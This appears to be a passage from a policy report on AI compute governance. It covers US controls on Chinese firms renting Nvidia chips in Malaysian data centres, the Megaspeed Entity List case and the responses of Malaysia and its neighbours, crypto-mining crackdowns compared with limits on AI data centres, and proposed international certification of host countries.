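The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but until November 2026 those controls covered physical hardware and not rented computing power (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*). A company from outside China would therefore usually buy the chips, place them in a Malaysian data center and rent the computing power to Chinese customers.

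This was generally legal, but in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew the chips would train models for weapons or military intelligence work in China.

People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Only part of that half is used for AI training, since the data centers also run social media and online shopping services. Nobody outside the industry can check the estimate, because Malaysian rules don't require data centers to disclose their end users.

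Nvidia asked more of cloud providers than the Malaysian government did. According to Teoh, it requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. The American company therefore had better access to information about who was using large Malaysian clusters than the ministry responsible for them.

The November rule allows little of this business without a licence. Its limit of 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s, which draw roughly 1 megawatt. If American officials treated all 55 operating data centers as separate sites, they could together provide Chinese companies with about 55 megawatts of advanced chips without a licence. The Chinese share of the market is around 700 megawatts. Some of that could continue without a licence because it runs on less advanced chips or falls under the rule's exemption for recommender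 systems, but large-scale training could not.

### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips and rented them out. It split off from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. At $30,000 each, that would pay for about 67,000 H100s, more than twice as many as a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

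The most serious allegation is that some of the chips ended up in China, which would have broken American export law. Separately, Tan cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. Even if that report is accurate, renting Alibaba chips that stayed in Malaysia would not by itself have been illegal at the time.

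Megaspeed rejects the allegations, saying that verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Its chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said the company took American export law extremely seriously and welcomed appropriate government scrutiny, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

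These questions were more than a year old when newspaper reports turned them into a political scandal in early November 2026. Teoh writes that the reports hardened opinion in Washington about the security of American technology. The scandal therefore affected the timing of the pressure on Malaysia at least as much as any new evidence about chips did.

### What investigators have done

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. The Department of Justice (2026) published a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November to correct what the two departments called inaccurate information. Bot Mutiny summarises their timeline:

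- In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents working with the Singaporean authorities carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, who was still chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The Commerce Department stopped its inquiry into Megaspeed after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, since Commerce could have stopped its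 own inquiry while the Justice Department continued its criminal probe.

Cooperation with the countries involved was also poor, by their account. Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the next day that his government had received no formal request from either the United States or Singapore. This weakens the idea that Malaysia simply ignored the problem, because a host country can hardly act on evidence that another government has not shared.

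As of late November, there were no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

### What the Entity List designation means

On 23 November the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Anyone supplying these companies needs a licence for every item covered by American export rules, which can include spare parts and software, and the bureau will normally refuse to grant one. A committee of several government departments can list a company without a trial or public consultation.

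The bureau cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion. It did not claim to have proved any diversion, nor did it identify chips that had reached an unauthorised user. The designation is a precaution rather than a finding of guilt, though its commercial effects are severe.

One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, belongs to Alibaba, according to a CNBC report that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights.

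The bureau listed three of the companies under Malaysia, but the Malaysian ministry recognised only two, Speedmatrix and MSFusion. The third, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary that does not appear in Malaysia's records as a data center operator or tenant. The discrepancy is small, but it suggests that several governments would find it hard to follow one customer across borders.

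A customer could also have subsidiaries that are not on the list. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule to cover affiliates of listed companies automatically, but it has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Until then, data center operators have to work out whether an unfamiliar tenant has links to a listed company.

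### Malaysia's first concessions in 2025

American pressure on Malaysia began long before the scandal. In March 2025 the trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. That July, President Trump threatened Malaysian goods with a 25% tariff. A week later Malaysia announced that it would require a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country.

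Malaysia's permit rule for chip exports is still in force. It makes smuggling through Malaysia riskier, since an exporter without a permit breaks Malaysian law as well as American law. But the rule doesn't cover chip imports, which the US government had asked about and for which Malaysia requires no licence. Without a reliable record of which chips arrived, inspectors at a data center can't easily tell which are missing.

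In a trade agreement signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia promised to cooperate on export controls and to keep its companies from undermining American controls. The agreement would take effect only after both governments completed their own procedures, and it did not itself impose any duties on data centers. It is mainly evidence of what the United States wanted. Neither the agreement nor Malaysia's permit requirement was aimed at renting chips, which American law still allowed.

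### Two weeks in November 2026

The Malaysian government's position changed quickly after the Megaspeed story broke. On 10 November, Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal request from a foreign authority. Two days later, he said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". At the same event, he said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers and their chips.

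His ministry said on 13 November that it had not cleared Speedmatrix or Megaspeed and was checking with Customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia. On 18 November, two days after the United States published its rule on remote access, Johari said data center operators should comply with it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government was also asking American officials for clarification on the licensing requirements and on providing services to third parties. The government planned to inform all 117 approved projects once it had an official answer.

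The deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament on 19 November that Malaysia would review chip shipments under its own law. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) links to an earlier report that police had been looking into alleged diversion since April 2025. On 24 November the ministry said Malaysia's investment agency would tell every data center operator not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven listed companies.

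That notice seems to go further than US law requires. The Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, and renting floor space to a listed company does not obviously count as supplying any of these.

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to export American AI chips | July 2025 | In force | Declared chips leaving Malaysia |
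| Promise to cooperate on export controls | October 2025 | A commitment between governments | Nothing directly |
| Payment for unused power | October 2026 | Announced policy | Operators that reserve too much power |
| Review of past shipments | November 2026 | Under way | Whether anyone re-exported imported chips |
| Notice about the seven listed companies | November 2026 | Advice to operators | Nothing, unless operators report back |
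| Law to monitor data centers and chips | November 2026 | Planned | Operators, sites, chip numbers and power use |

Only the permit is clearly binding on companies. The notice may still work, because a data center that ignores it risks losing its chip supply. The planned law would provide the most information, but the government could weaken or drop it if the scandal fades.

US pressure best explains the timing of Malaysia's response. On 12 November the government saw no law under which it could investigate Speedmatrix, but by 24 November it was telling the whole industry to refuse the company's business. Nobody had published proof of diversion in the meantime, but the United States had restricted chip supplies, threatened countries that tolerate evasion and listed the company. Malaysia also had its own reasons to tighten its rules, including the strain on its grid, and the police inquiry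 shows that it had not been completely passive.

### What the planned law would and wouldn't detect

Companies planning a data center would have to tell the government who will operate it, where it will be and how many AI chips they will bring in. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that operators would have to disclose their electricity use, which officials could compare with the number of chips declared. If a site declares thousands of chips but uses very little power, some of the chips may be elsewhere.

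The article points out that power consumption varies and that physical audits are lacking. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the chips would draw 12.75 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. AI data centers average 60–80% of capacity, so a reading of 8 megawatts would look normal. But if the operator had moved 2,000 of the chips to China, the other 8,000 could produce the same reading by running at 78%. Power data can reveal an empty building, but an inspector would have to count the chips to notice that a fifth were missing.

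The reporting duty would also have a large gap. Data centers won't have to declare chips that fall outside American export controls, according to The Star's *Johari* (2026). The exemption would mainly cover older and weaker chips, which saves operators paperwork. If it also covers AI chips that Chinese companies design and make without American technology, an operator could fill a data center with them and declare nothing. The United States treats some of Huawei's chips as subject to its rules, so whether those chips are exempt will depend on the wording of the law.

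### How lenders and investors reacted

Investors reacted before the American rule came out. YTL Power, whose group rents space to Speedmatrix, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion (about $1.35 billion), in the week of 10 November. An analyst told Teoh that the damage would depend on how much of YTL's capacity Megaspeed used, whether its contracts were enforceable, and whether another customer would replace it.

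Bankers said about half of all financing deals for planned data centers had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. One executive at an investment bank said no lender would lend to a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it. This resembles grey-listing, except that Malaysian banks were responding to American chip policy before anyone had formally listed a Malaysian company.

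The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identifies projects that depend on Chinese demand as the most exposed and notes that the industry already faced questions over financing and returns. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. The former project manager was more pessimistic and thought up to half the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built.

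Most of these assessments come from a few people with money at stake, several of them anonymous, and they date from the first two weeks. The lost capacity might also never have been built anyway. But a host government can't wait for better data. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year, so even a temporary halt is expensive.

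American companies, which are largely exempt from the new licence requirement, could use some of the data center capacity that Chinese customers give up. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor across all industries this year, at about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore at about RM38 billion each. Malaysia could therefore lose much of its Chinese business without losing AI capacity.

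### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore has less room for data centers than Malaysia, but it is home to the headquarters of many regional companies that buy chips, so it has authority over those buyers even when the chips are in Johor. In a separate matter in February 2025, Singapore prosecutors brought fraud charges, rather than an export control case, against three men accused of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. A minister said the servers had gone on to Malaysia.

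That approach partly answers Johari's objection that he could see no law to use. A buyer who deceives a supplier may commit fraud even where renting chips to a Chinese customer is legal. But the approach requires a false statement, so it would not work against an operator who had been honest with its supplier.

Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in late November that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing and that he did not want companies to use his country to get around American controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that his government was also reviewing the new American rule.

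Thailand and Indonesia host much less AI capacity than Malaysia, and less is publicly known about their governments' responses. Both face the same American licence requirement as Malaysia, and each has a Megaspeed subsidiary on the Entity List. In one example of how rental worked, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, with the Shanghai start-up INF Tech as the intended customer. At about 36,000 TPP each, they provide roughly seven times the amount that now requires a licence.

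If Malaysia enforces its new measures and its neighbours do not enforce similar ones, some customers may move there. The American rule limits this because it covers data centers everywhere, but Malaysia's planned disclosure law would apply only within Malaysia.

### More control over chips but none over training

Malaysia has gained no oversight of what developers train. Under the planned law, an official would learn that a site in Johor had 29,000 H100s, who operated it and how much electricity it used. The official could work out that the site could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 100 days, but would not know whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions, whose model it was running, or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

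A split run would be even less visible. A quarter of that run needs about 7,200 chips, which would not stand out in a country with 55 operating data centers. The disclosures would not connect the site to others in the Gulf or India, and the developer could be an American company unaffected by either the Malaysian notice or the new limit on remote access.

The government knows little about customers either. According to The Star, the ministry told parliament in late November that operators had not yet given it details of their China-based customers, who were at the center of the dispute. Operators may soon have better records, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security now requires them to investigate who owns their customers.

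Malaysia could use its planned chip import form to also collect each customer's parent company and total chip-hours. Officials could then estimate how much compute each large job used and share the figures with other host countries. This would add little work for operators, who already collect the information, and would harm Malaysia much less than losing its chip supply.

So far the United States has not asked Malaysia for training reports. Malaysia made concessions on exports, customers and shipments because American officials cared about those things and could cut off its supply of chips. It might well agree to training reports too, since it attracted data centers with land and power and never advertised secrecy. A government that had built its industry on secrecy, or could get enough chips from another supplier, would have more reason to refuse.

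## Why host countries turned against crypto mining, and whether AI data centers face the same

Pressure on a host country can also come from inside it. Between 2021 and 2025, governments from Kazakhstan to Kuwait taxed, disconnected or banned Bitcoin miners because of the electricity they used. AI data centers need more power per site than most mines, and they now face protests and limits too. But data centers bring in far more investment, and national governments usually want them.

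Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to guess a number. Whoever guesses it first adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. The industry measures its computing power by hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second. Mining machines can't train AI models, but mining and AI data centers are comparable because both use a lot of electricity to make something they export over the internet.

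### How cheap power attracts miners and then runs short

Electricity is a miner's main running cost. A typical machine costs roughly $3,000 and draws about 3.5 kilowatts around the clock. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's power costs about $3,070, roughly the price of the machine. At 4 cents, it costs about $1,230. Miners therefore look for the cheapest power, which is often cheap because a government subsidises it or a new dam produces more than local people can use.

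Miners can arrive within months, while a new power station takes years to build. Once demand catches up with supply, everyone's bill goes up if prices follow the market. If the government fixes prices, the grid operator has to cut some customers off, usually in the coldest or hottest weeks of the year.

Crypto miners are an obvious target for governments because they employ few people, many never register, and their product does nothing for the neighbours. A critic of American mining told Daily Yonder (2022) that most sites employ fewer than ten people to manage their machines while receiving large tax breaks. Governments raise miners' costs, disconnect them or ban them, and the miners look for another country. *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026), a commentary on the industry, calls miners "unusually mobile" and traces their moves to North America, Latin America, Central Asia and Africa after China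 banned them.

### What mining added to power bills in New York

The best estimate of what mining costs neighbours comes from Upstate New York, where cold weather and hydropower attracted miners early. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) uses changes in the price of Bitcoin, because miners choose places where power is already cheap, which would make a comparison of towns with and without mines misleading. When Bitcoin's price rises, miners buy more electricity, but households have no particular reason to. If local power prices then rise too, the miners are probably responsible.

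Households and small businesses hardly cut their consumption when prices rose. A 10% price increase reduced household use by 0.7% and small business use by 1.7%. The average household paid an extra $88 a year and the average small business $168. Across the region, that came to $204 million for households and $92 million for small businesses. Local governments collected almost $40 million more in revenue, which offset about 14% of these extra costs.

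Power producers also gained about $62 million by the economists' rough estimate, though that money did not necessarily stay in the area. The study has weak points. No register of mines exists, so the economists located them through local news reports. Two of the three economists also had funding from an initiative run by Ripple, whose own cryptocurrency does not need mining.

In China, where provinces fixed electricity prices, the damage was to investment and wages instead. The economists found evidence of mining in 52 of 218 inland cities. After miners arrived, business investment in those cities fell by 19% a year and wages by 10%, compared with similar cities, probably because mines took power that factories would have used. These effects are very large, and the economists do not expect them to apply to big cities such as Beijing.

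An ordinary data center can crowd out other businesses in the same way. In 2023 the Norwegian ammunition maker Nammo complained that it couldn't expand a factory because a data center serving TikTok was using so much of the local electricity. The utility replied that it supplied customers in the order they applied.

### China's ban and where the miners went

China hosted between 65% and 82% of the world's mining in the decade before its ban, according to Benetton and colleagues. In 2021 the government banned mining and all cryptocurrency trading, citing financial stability and energy conservation (LexisNexis, *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*). China only partly fits the cycle, because its government had reasons to dislike cryptocurrency even when power was plentiful.

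The world's hashrate fell to 57 EH/s in late June 2021 but recovered to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, by 21 December. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that the United States' share of the total rose from 22% in June 2021 to 35% in August and 38% the following January, while Kazakhstan's reached 18% in August.

The figures for China itself are harder to believe. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) reports that China's recorded share of global Bitcoin mining fell from 34.3% in June to zero in July, then rose to 22.3% in September. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity that quickly. The Cambridge researchers think many miners never stopped and hid their location until they felt safe.

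Miners can easily hide from the Cambridge map because it relies on internet addresses. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the rewards, and a few pools tell Cambridge which countries their members connect from. According to the center's *Methodology* page, those pools covered only 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate. Miners can also appear to be in another country by connecting through a server there. Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 5% of all mining, although the researchers know of no significant mines in either.

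The map ends in January 2022. Cambridge has since surveyed mining companies, but The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* notes that the first survey probably overstated the American share because American companies participated heavily. More recent figures for each country come from Hashrate Index, a service of the mining company Luxor. They are one vendor's estimates, so small differences between countries mean little.

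Hashrate figures suggest that China's ban on crypto mining never fully worked. China had 145 EH/s in late 2025, 14% of the world total, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). ForkLog reports that police raided mines in Xinjiang that December, and by mid-2026 China's figure had fallen to 115 EH/s. This was a drop of about a fifth, compared with 9% for the whole network, so the raids probably had some effect. China was still the third-largest mining country at that point, five years after the ban.

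### Kazakhstan's boom and the winter shutoff

Kazakhstan at first encouraged miners. It passed a law to tax them, and a minister predicted that investment in mining would reach 500 billion tenge ($1.2 billion) by 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan to restrict crypto miners amid power shortages*. Then China's mining ban sent far more miners across the border than the government had expected. *It's a mess* (2022) reports that peak electricity demand rose by about 1,500 megawatts, or 7%, in the first three quarters of 2021, and that blackouts became more frequent.

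Officials blamed the miners, especially unregistered ones. The deputy energy minister said only 50 mining companies were registered and the rest worked "in the shadows" (The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan’s Power Shortages* (2021)). But according to QazaqGreen's *Mining Gambit* (2022), the national grid operator, KEGOC, also cited a high rate of accidents at power stations.

The government acted quickly once winter came:

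- In October 2021 it announced that it would cut off miners' power.
- From 1 January 2022, miners had to pay an extra 1 tenge (about 0.23 cents) per kilowatt-hour, under a law that PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan* (2021) describes. By February, legislators wanted to raise it to 10 tenge.
- In a memo dated 21 January, KEGOC cancelled all planned supply to miners from 24 to 31 January (CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022)).

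The head of a miners' association said the power cuts to miners had actually begun on 17 January, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid*. The miners said they therefore could not have caused the blackout that hit Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on 25 January. All the large sites were off for about a month, according to a local consultant cited in The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*. Some companies left the country.

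Mass protests had also broken out that January over a jump in fuel prices, and at least 238 people died in the unrest. bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* reports that some observers also saw the power shortages as a major cause of the protests. Afterwards the government, despite having earlier encouraged mining, restricted miners' access to the grid and disconnected even mines run by relatives of powerful people.

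Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. By mid-2026 it had fallen to about 15 EH/s, and the country had dropped out of the top ten, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Philpot attributes the decline to electricity rationing, a crackdown on illegal mines and a rule forcing miners to sell coins through the country's financial center. The government recently signed a decree that gives miners tax exemptions and lets them use gas power, so the cycle may start again.

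The city in the bne IntelliNews headline is Ekibastuz, where Kazakhstan is now building Data Center Valley.

### Other crackdowns, from Iran to Ethiopia

**Iran** licensed miners from 2019 and charged them more for power than households paid, so most avoided licensing. In May 2021, when drought had reduced hydropower and cities were losing electricity, the government banned all mining for four months. Mining recovered, partly because it turned subsidised energy into money that sanctions could not easily block. American and Israeli strikes damaged the energy system in February 2026, and Philpot reports that Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s.

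**Kosovo** banned mining in January 2022 after a breakdown at its main coal plant forced it to import expensive power. Police seized hundreds of machines within days. Many were in the mostly Serb north, where residents had not paid electricity bills for two decades, so mining was almost free.

**Kuwait** sells power to households for a small fraction of what it costs to produce. In spring 2025, facing summer blackouts, the government raided homes in the Al-Wafrah area that were mining crypto. Some of these homes used up to 20 times as much electricity as a normal house. The electricity ministry said consumption in the area fell by 55% within about a week.

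**Russia** legalised mining in 2024 but prohibits it where the grid is weak. It banned mining in ten regions, including Dagestan and Chechnya, from January 2025 until 2031. It later extended the ban to southern Irkutsk, where cheap hydropower had attracted many miners. Russia is still the second-largest miner, with 17% of the world's hashrate.

**Paraguay** has more hydropower from the Itaipú dam than it can use. Its senate debated suspending mining in 2024, but the government instead raised electricity prices for miners and lengthened prison sentences for stealing power. In the year to mid-2026, Paraguay's hashrate rose 26% to 44 EH/s, the fourth-highest in the world.

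**Ethiopia** also sold miners surplus hydropower from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. It stopped issuing new permits in mid-2025 but let existing miners continue. Its hashrate has fallen from a peak of 27.5 EH/s to about 23 EH/s. The state's investment company is now seeking stakes in new mines.

### How much mining the bans stopped

Bans mostly moved mining to other places or drove it underground. Benetton and colleagues warned that a town that bans mining would probably just pass the problem to another town. Kuwait's raids cut electricity consumption sharply in one district, but the miners may have restarted elsewhere.

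Small mines are especially hard to eliminate. Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, an average of about 25 per raid (*Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real*, 2026). They were mainly looking for stolen electricity, which the energy ministry linked to about 14,000 sites and $1.1 billion in losses over five years. If each seized machine drew 3.5 kilowatts, together they would have used about 265 megawatts, less than a fifth of what Malaysia's legal data centers use.

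A ban can also leave the government's own mines running. Venezuela reaffirmed its nationwide ban in May 2026, yet the country's estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. An industry researcher cited by Philpot says the state does most of the mining there, using power the grid cannot deliver to customers, while police pursue private miners.

The world's hashrate fell by about 12% between December 2025 and mid-2026 because the price of Bitcoin had halved and many machines no longer covered their costs. Bans were not the main cause. The United States, which has no national ban, lost more capacity between March and June than any other country.

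AI training would be much harder than crypto mining to continue secretly after a ban. A miner can spread machines across hundreds of houses because each one works independently, while even a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run needs thousands of closely linked chips in one place.

### How AI data centers differ from mines

| | Bitcoin mine | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful size | One machine, 3.5 kilowatts | About 9 megawatts for a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run |
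| Equipment cost per megawatt | About $0.9 million | $25 million to $40 million |
| Moving abroad | The owner ships the machines | The owner mostly can't, but a customer can rent elsewhere |
| Power supply | Often surplus or interruptible, sometimes stolen | Usually a long-term contract for constant supply |
| Permanent jobs | Often fewer than ten | Dozens to a few hundred |
| Taxes | Small, and often reduced by tax breaks | Potentially large, but also often reduced |
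| Political backing | Weak unless the state owns the mine | Strong nationally, weaker locally |

The most important difference is that AI data centers spend far more on equipment relative to power. Kazakhstan's proposed levy of 10 tenge (about 2.3 cents) per kilowatt-hour would raise the power bill of a miner paying 4 cents by more than half. A 100-megawatt AI data center would owe about $20 million a year, or 2% to 3% of the yearly cost of its chips. The kind of tax that drives out miners is therefore too small to discourage AI data centers, so a government that wants to discourage them would have to refuse them a grid connection or cut off their power.

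Cutting off power to AI data centers also does the host more harm than cutting off miners. A miner who loses power for a week loses a week's income, while an outage at an AI data center may break contracts with customers, leave billions of dollars of chips idle and make other investors wonder whether they will be cut off next. These harms limit the leverage that the obsolescing bargain gives the host.

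On the other hand, mines put less strain on a grid than their total consumption suggests. Ethan Vera, an executive at Luxor, told Philpot that mines can shut down "in an instant when supply is tight", which the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do. Luxor sells services to miners, so it benefits from this argument, but grid operators make it too. AI training could become more flexible than other AI work, since no customer is waiting for an answer, and methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let the other sites keep training when one goes offline.

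In the United States, AI data centers are replacing crypto mines on the same sites. Mining companies own land with large grid connections, which AI companies badly need. Philpot counts more than $70 billion in announced contracts, and *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that one company, Hut 8, has $26.6 billion of them. Local residents then live near a bigger and less flexible facility, though one that pays more.

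Governments that dislike crypto mining often welcome AI data centers. Norway turned against new mining facilities in 2025, and its digitalisation minister complained that they bring few jobs and little income. That summer, OpenAI and its partners announced a 230-megawatt AI data center near Narvik, in northern Norway, that would also run on hydropower.

### Where data centers now face limits

Israel is the clearest current example of a government limiting data centers because of their power use. In July 2026 its Electricity Authority stopped processing connection requests for 140 days, after developers applied for 27,000 megawatts, about three times the country's average consumption (Globes, *Electricity Authority halts server farm permits*, 2026). The authority had already committed 1,500 megawatts to data centers.

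In October the authority's board decided to limit each new data center to 200 megawatts and all of them together to 1,300. NEWSru.co.il's *Управление электроэнергии ограничит мощность новых дата-центров 200 Мв* (2026) reports that officials worry about very large sites suddenly disconnecting, which can disturb the grid's frequency and cause widespread blackouts. Developers had applied for 50 sites above the limit, including one of 1,100 megawatts at a former tyre factory in Hadera.

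Each developer would also have to deposit a guarantee of 2 million shekels per megawatt, or 400 million shekels (over $100 million) for the largest permitted site. The guarantee is meant to deter speculators who reserve grid capacity without intending to build. Of the 1,300 megawatts, 300 would serve only domestic users, according to NEWSru.co.il, and the rest could serve foreign customers. Globes still described the policy as a proposal in late October, when the authority published the full text for public comment.

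The Israeli government is rationing among data center projects that it wants, whereas Kazakhstan and Kosovo were trying to remove miners. An adviser to the prime minister is promoting a law that would treat data centers as national infrastructure, and *רק 4% מהבקשות יאושרו* (ארץ, 2026) reports that developers may be able to get land without a public tender.

The same is largely true of Johor. Residents near construction sites have complained about dust and noise, and many worry about water. In November 2025 the state government said it would stop approving the types of data center that use the most water, but it continued to approve others.

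Ireland, where data centers used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, went further. For several years the grid operator accepted almost no new data centers around Dublin. The regulator has since begun allowing them again if developers provide enough generating capacity of their own.

Opposition elsewhere in Europe and in the United States is becoming more organised. DCD's *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe* reports on a campaign called Stop Dirty Data Centres. American localities voted for moratoria and other restrictions in the November 2026 elections. DCD reports that a state senator in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, has proposed a three-year moratorium. Some Virginia counties depend heavily on taxes from data centers, so tax revenue evidently isn't enough to prevent opposition.

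### Opposition over power and water is not opposition to unsafe AI

People who object to a data center because of their electricity bills would object just as much if it stored videos instead of training AI. A developer can often satisfy them by paying for its own power station, recycling water or moving the noisy cooling equipment, but these measures don't reveal what it is training. A safety regulator might accept a site that the neighbours hate if the developer reported its training runs and tested its models.

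Israel's limit shows how little the two goals overlap. If cooling and other equipment need 30% extra power, a 200-megawatt data center could run about 120,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 24 days. The limit would have to be below about 48 megawatts to prevent a single site from completing such a run in 100 days. A developer who split the run equally among four sites could finish it in the same time with only 12 megawatts at each.

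Power permits could still help safety regulators, because they show who plans to build a large site and where. Israel plans to go further. Globes' *Data centers construction will resume under strict conditions* (2026) reports that a new national AI directorate will scrutinise data center projects before they get building permits. No requirement to report large training runs has been announced, but if the directorate added one, a process that began with a power shortage would produce real oversight.

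Local opposition could also make compute havens more likely. Singapore's limits on data centers helped create the boom in Johor. If Europe and parts of the United States restrict construction, companies will build more in countries with spare power, including some that require no reporting. Protests in Dublin or Virginia may bring residents cleaner air and lower bills but also move chips to places with less supervision.

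### Which hosts a power shortage could close

A power shortage could shut a haven by accident, and among the candidates this is most likely in Kazakhstan. The country already consumes more electricity than it generates, and it has cut off crypto miners before, with only three days' written notice. The owners of Data Center Valley will have more influence than the miners had, especially if the government treats the project as a source of national prestige, but they may still lose power in a cold winter.

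A short shutoff would do little to stop a split run. Suppose a developer divides a 100-day run equally among four sites, one of them in Kazakhstan, and uses a training method that tolerates interruptions. If that site lost power for eight days, the length of the January 2022 shutoff for miners planned in KEGOC's memo, the whole run would take about two days longer. A month without power would add about a week. Only a permanent closure would seriously delay the run, and even then the other three sites could finish it in at most 134 days total.

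Malaysia is less exposed. A full 10^26 FLOP run would need 37 megawatts before cooling, about 0.2% of peak demand on the peninsula. A shortage there would more likely block new data centers than close existing ones, so a developer who had already rented chips could keep using them.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, two of the three strongest candidates after Malaysia, are the least likely to turn against AI data centers. Both can build power stations quickly, and neither allows much public protest. State-backed companies are also behind their largest AI projects, and Venezuela's experience suggests that governments tend to spare computing they own.

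Paraguay's electricity surplus has protected its crypto miners through a downturn that closed mines elsewhere, and it would probably protect an AI data center too. But Ethiopia's freeze on permits shows that a surplus can run out when enough customers draw on it.

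## International certification, blacklists and treaties aimed at uncooperative hosts

Chip suppliers and power shortages can close a compute haven, but usually for reasons that have little to do with what developers train there. Several researchers have proposed international schemes aimed directly at countries that host large training runs without supervising them. The proposals range from restricting trade with those countries to allowing military strikes on their data centers. No such scheme is in force, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

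### The steps any scheme has to complete

Whatever its legal form, a scheme needs ways to detect a large site, find out who is using it, judge whether the host country supervises it, penalize the host if it doesn't, and let the host regain good standing. Governments and companies already have tools for each step, though they built most of them for other purposes.

| Step | What exists today | What is only proposed |
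|---|---|---|
| Notice the site | Satellite images, power data and chip sales records | An international register of AI chips |
| Identify the user | Customer records at cloud companies | Reports from providers everywhere to a shared body |
| Judge the host | American lists based on the risk of diversion | Audits of how well a country oversees training |
| Impose a cost | American export controls | Joint limits on trade with countries that fail |
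| Offer a way back | Licences and private deals with the US government | Published conditions for regaining good standing |

A blacklist like the Financial Action Task Force's names countries that fall short and leaves the rest alone, while certification treats every country as unapproved until it passes. Certification suits compute better because blacklisting a country takes much longer than a training run. But it initially treats a country that has never considered AI training the same as one that deliberately offers lax oversight to attract business.

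### Certifying countries instead of companies

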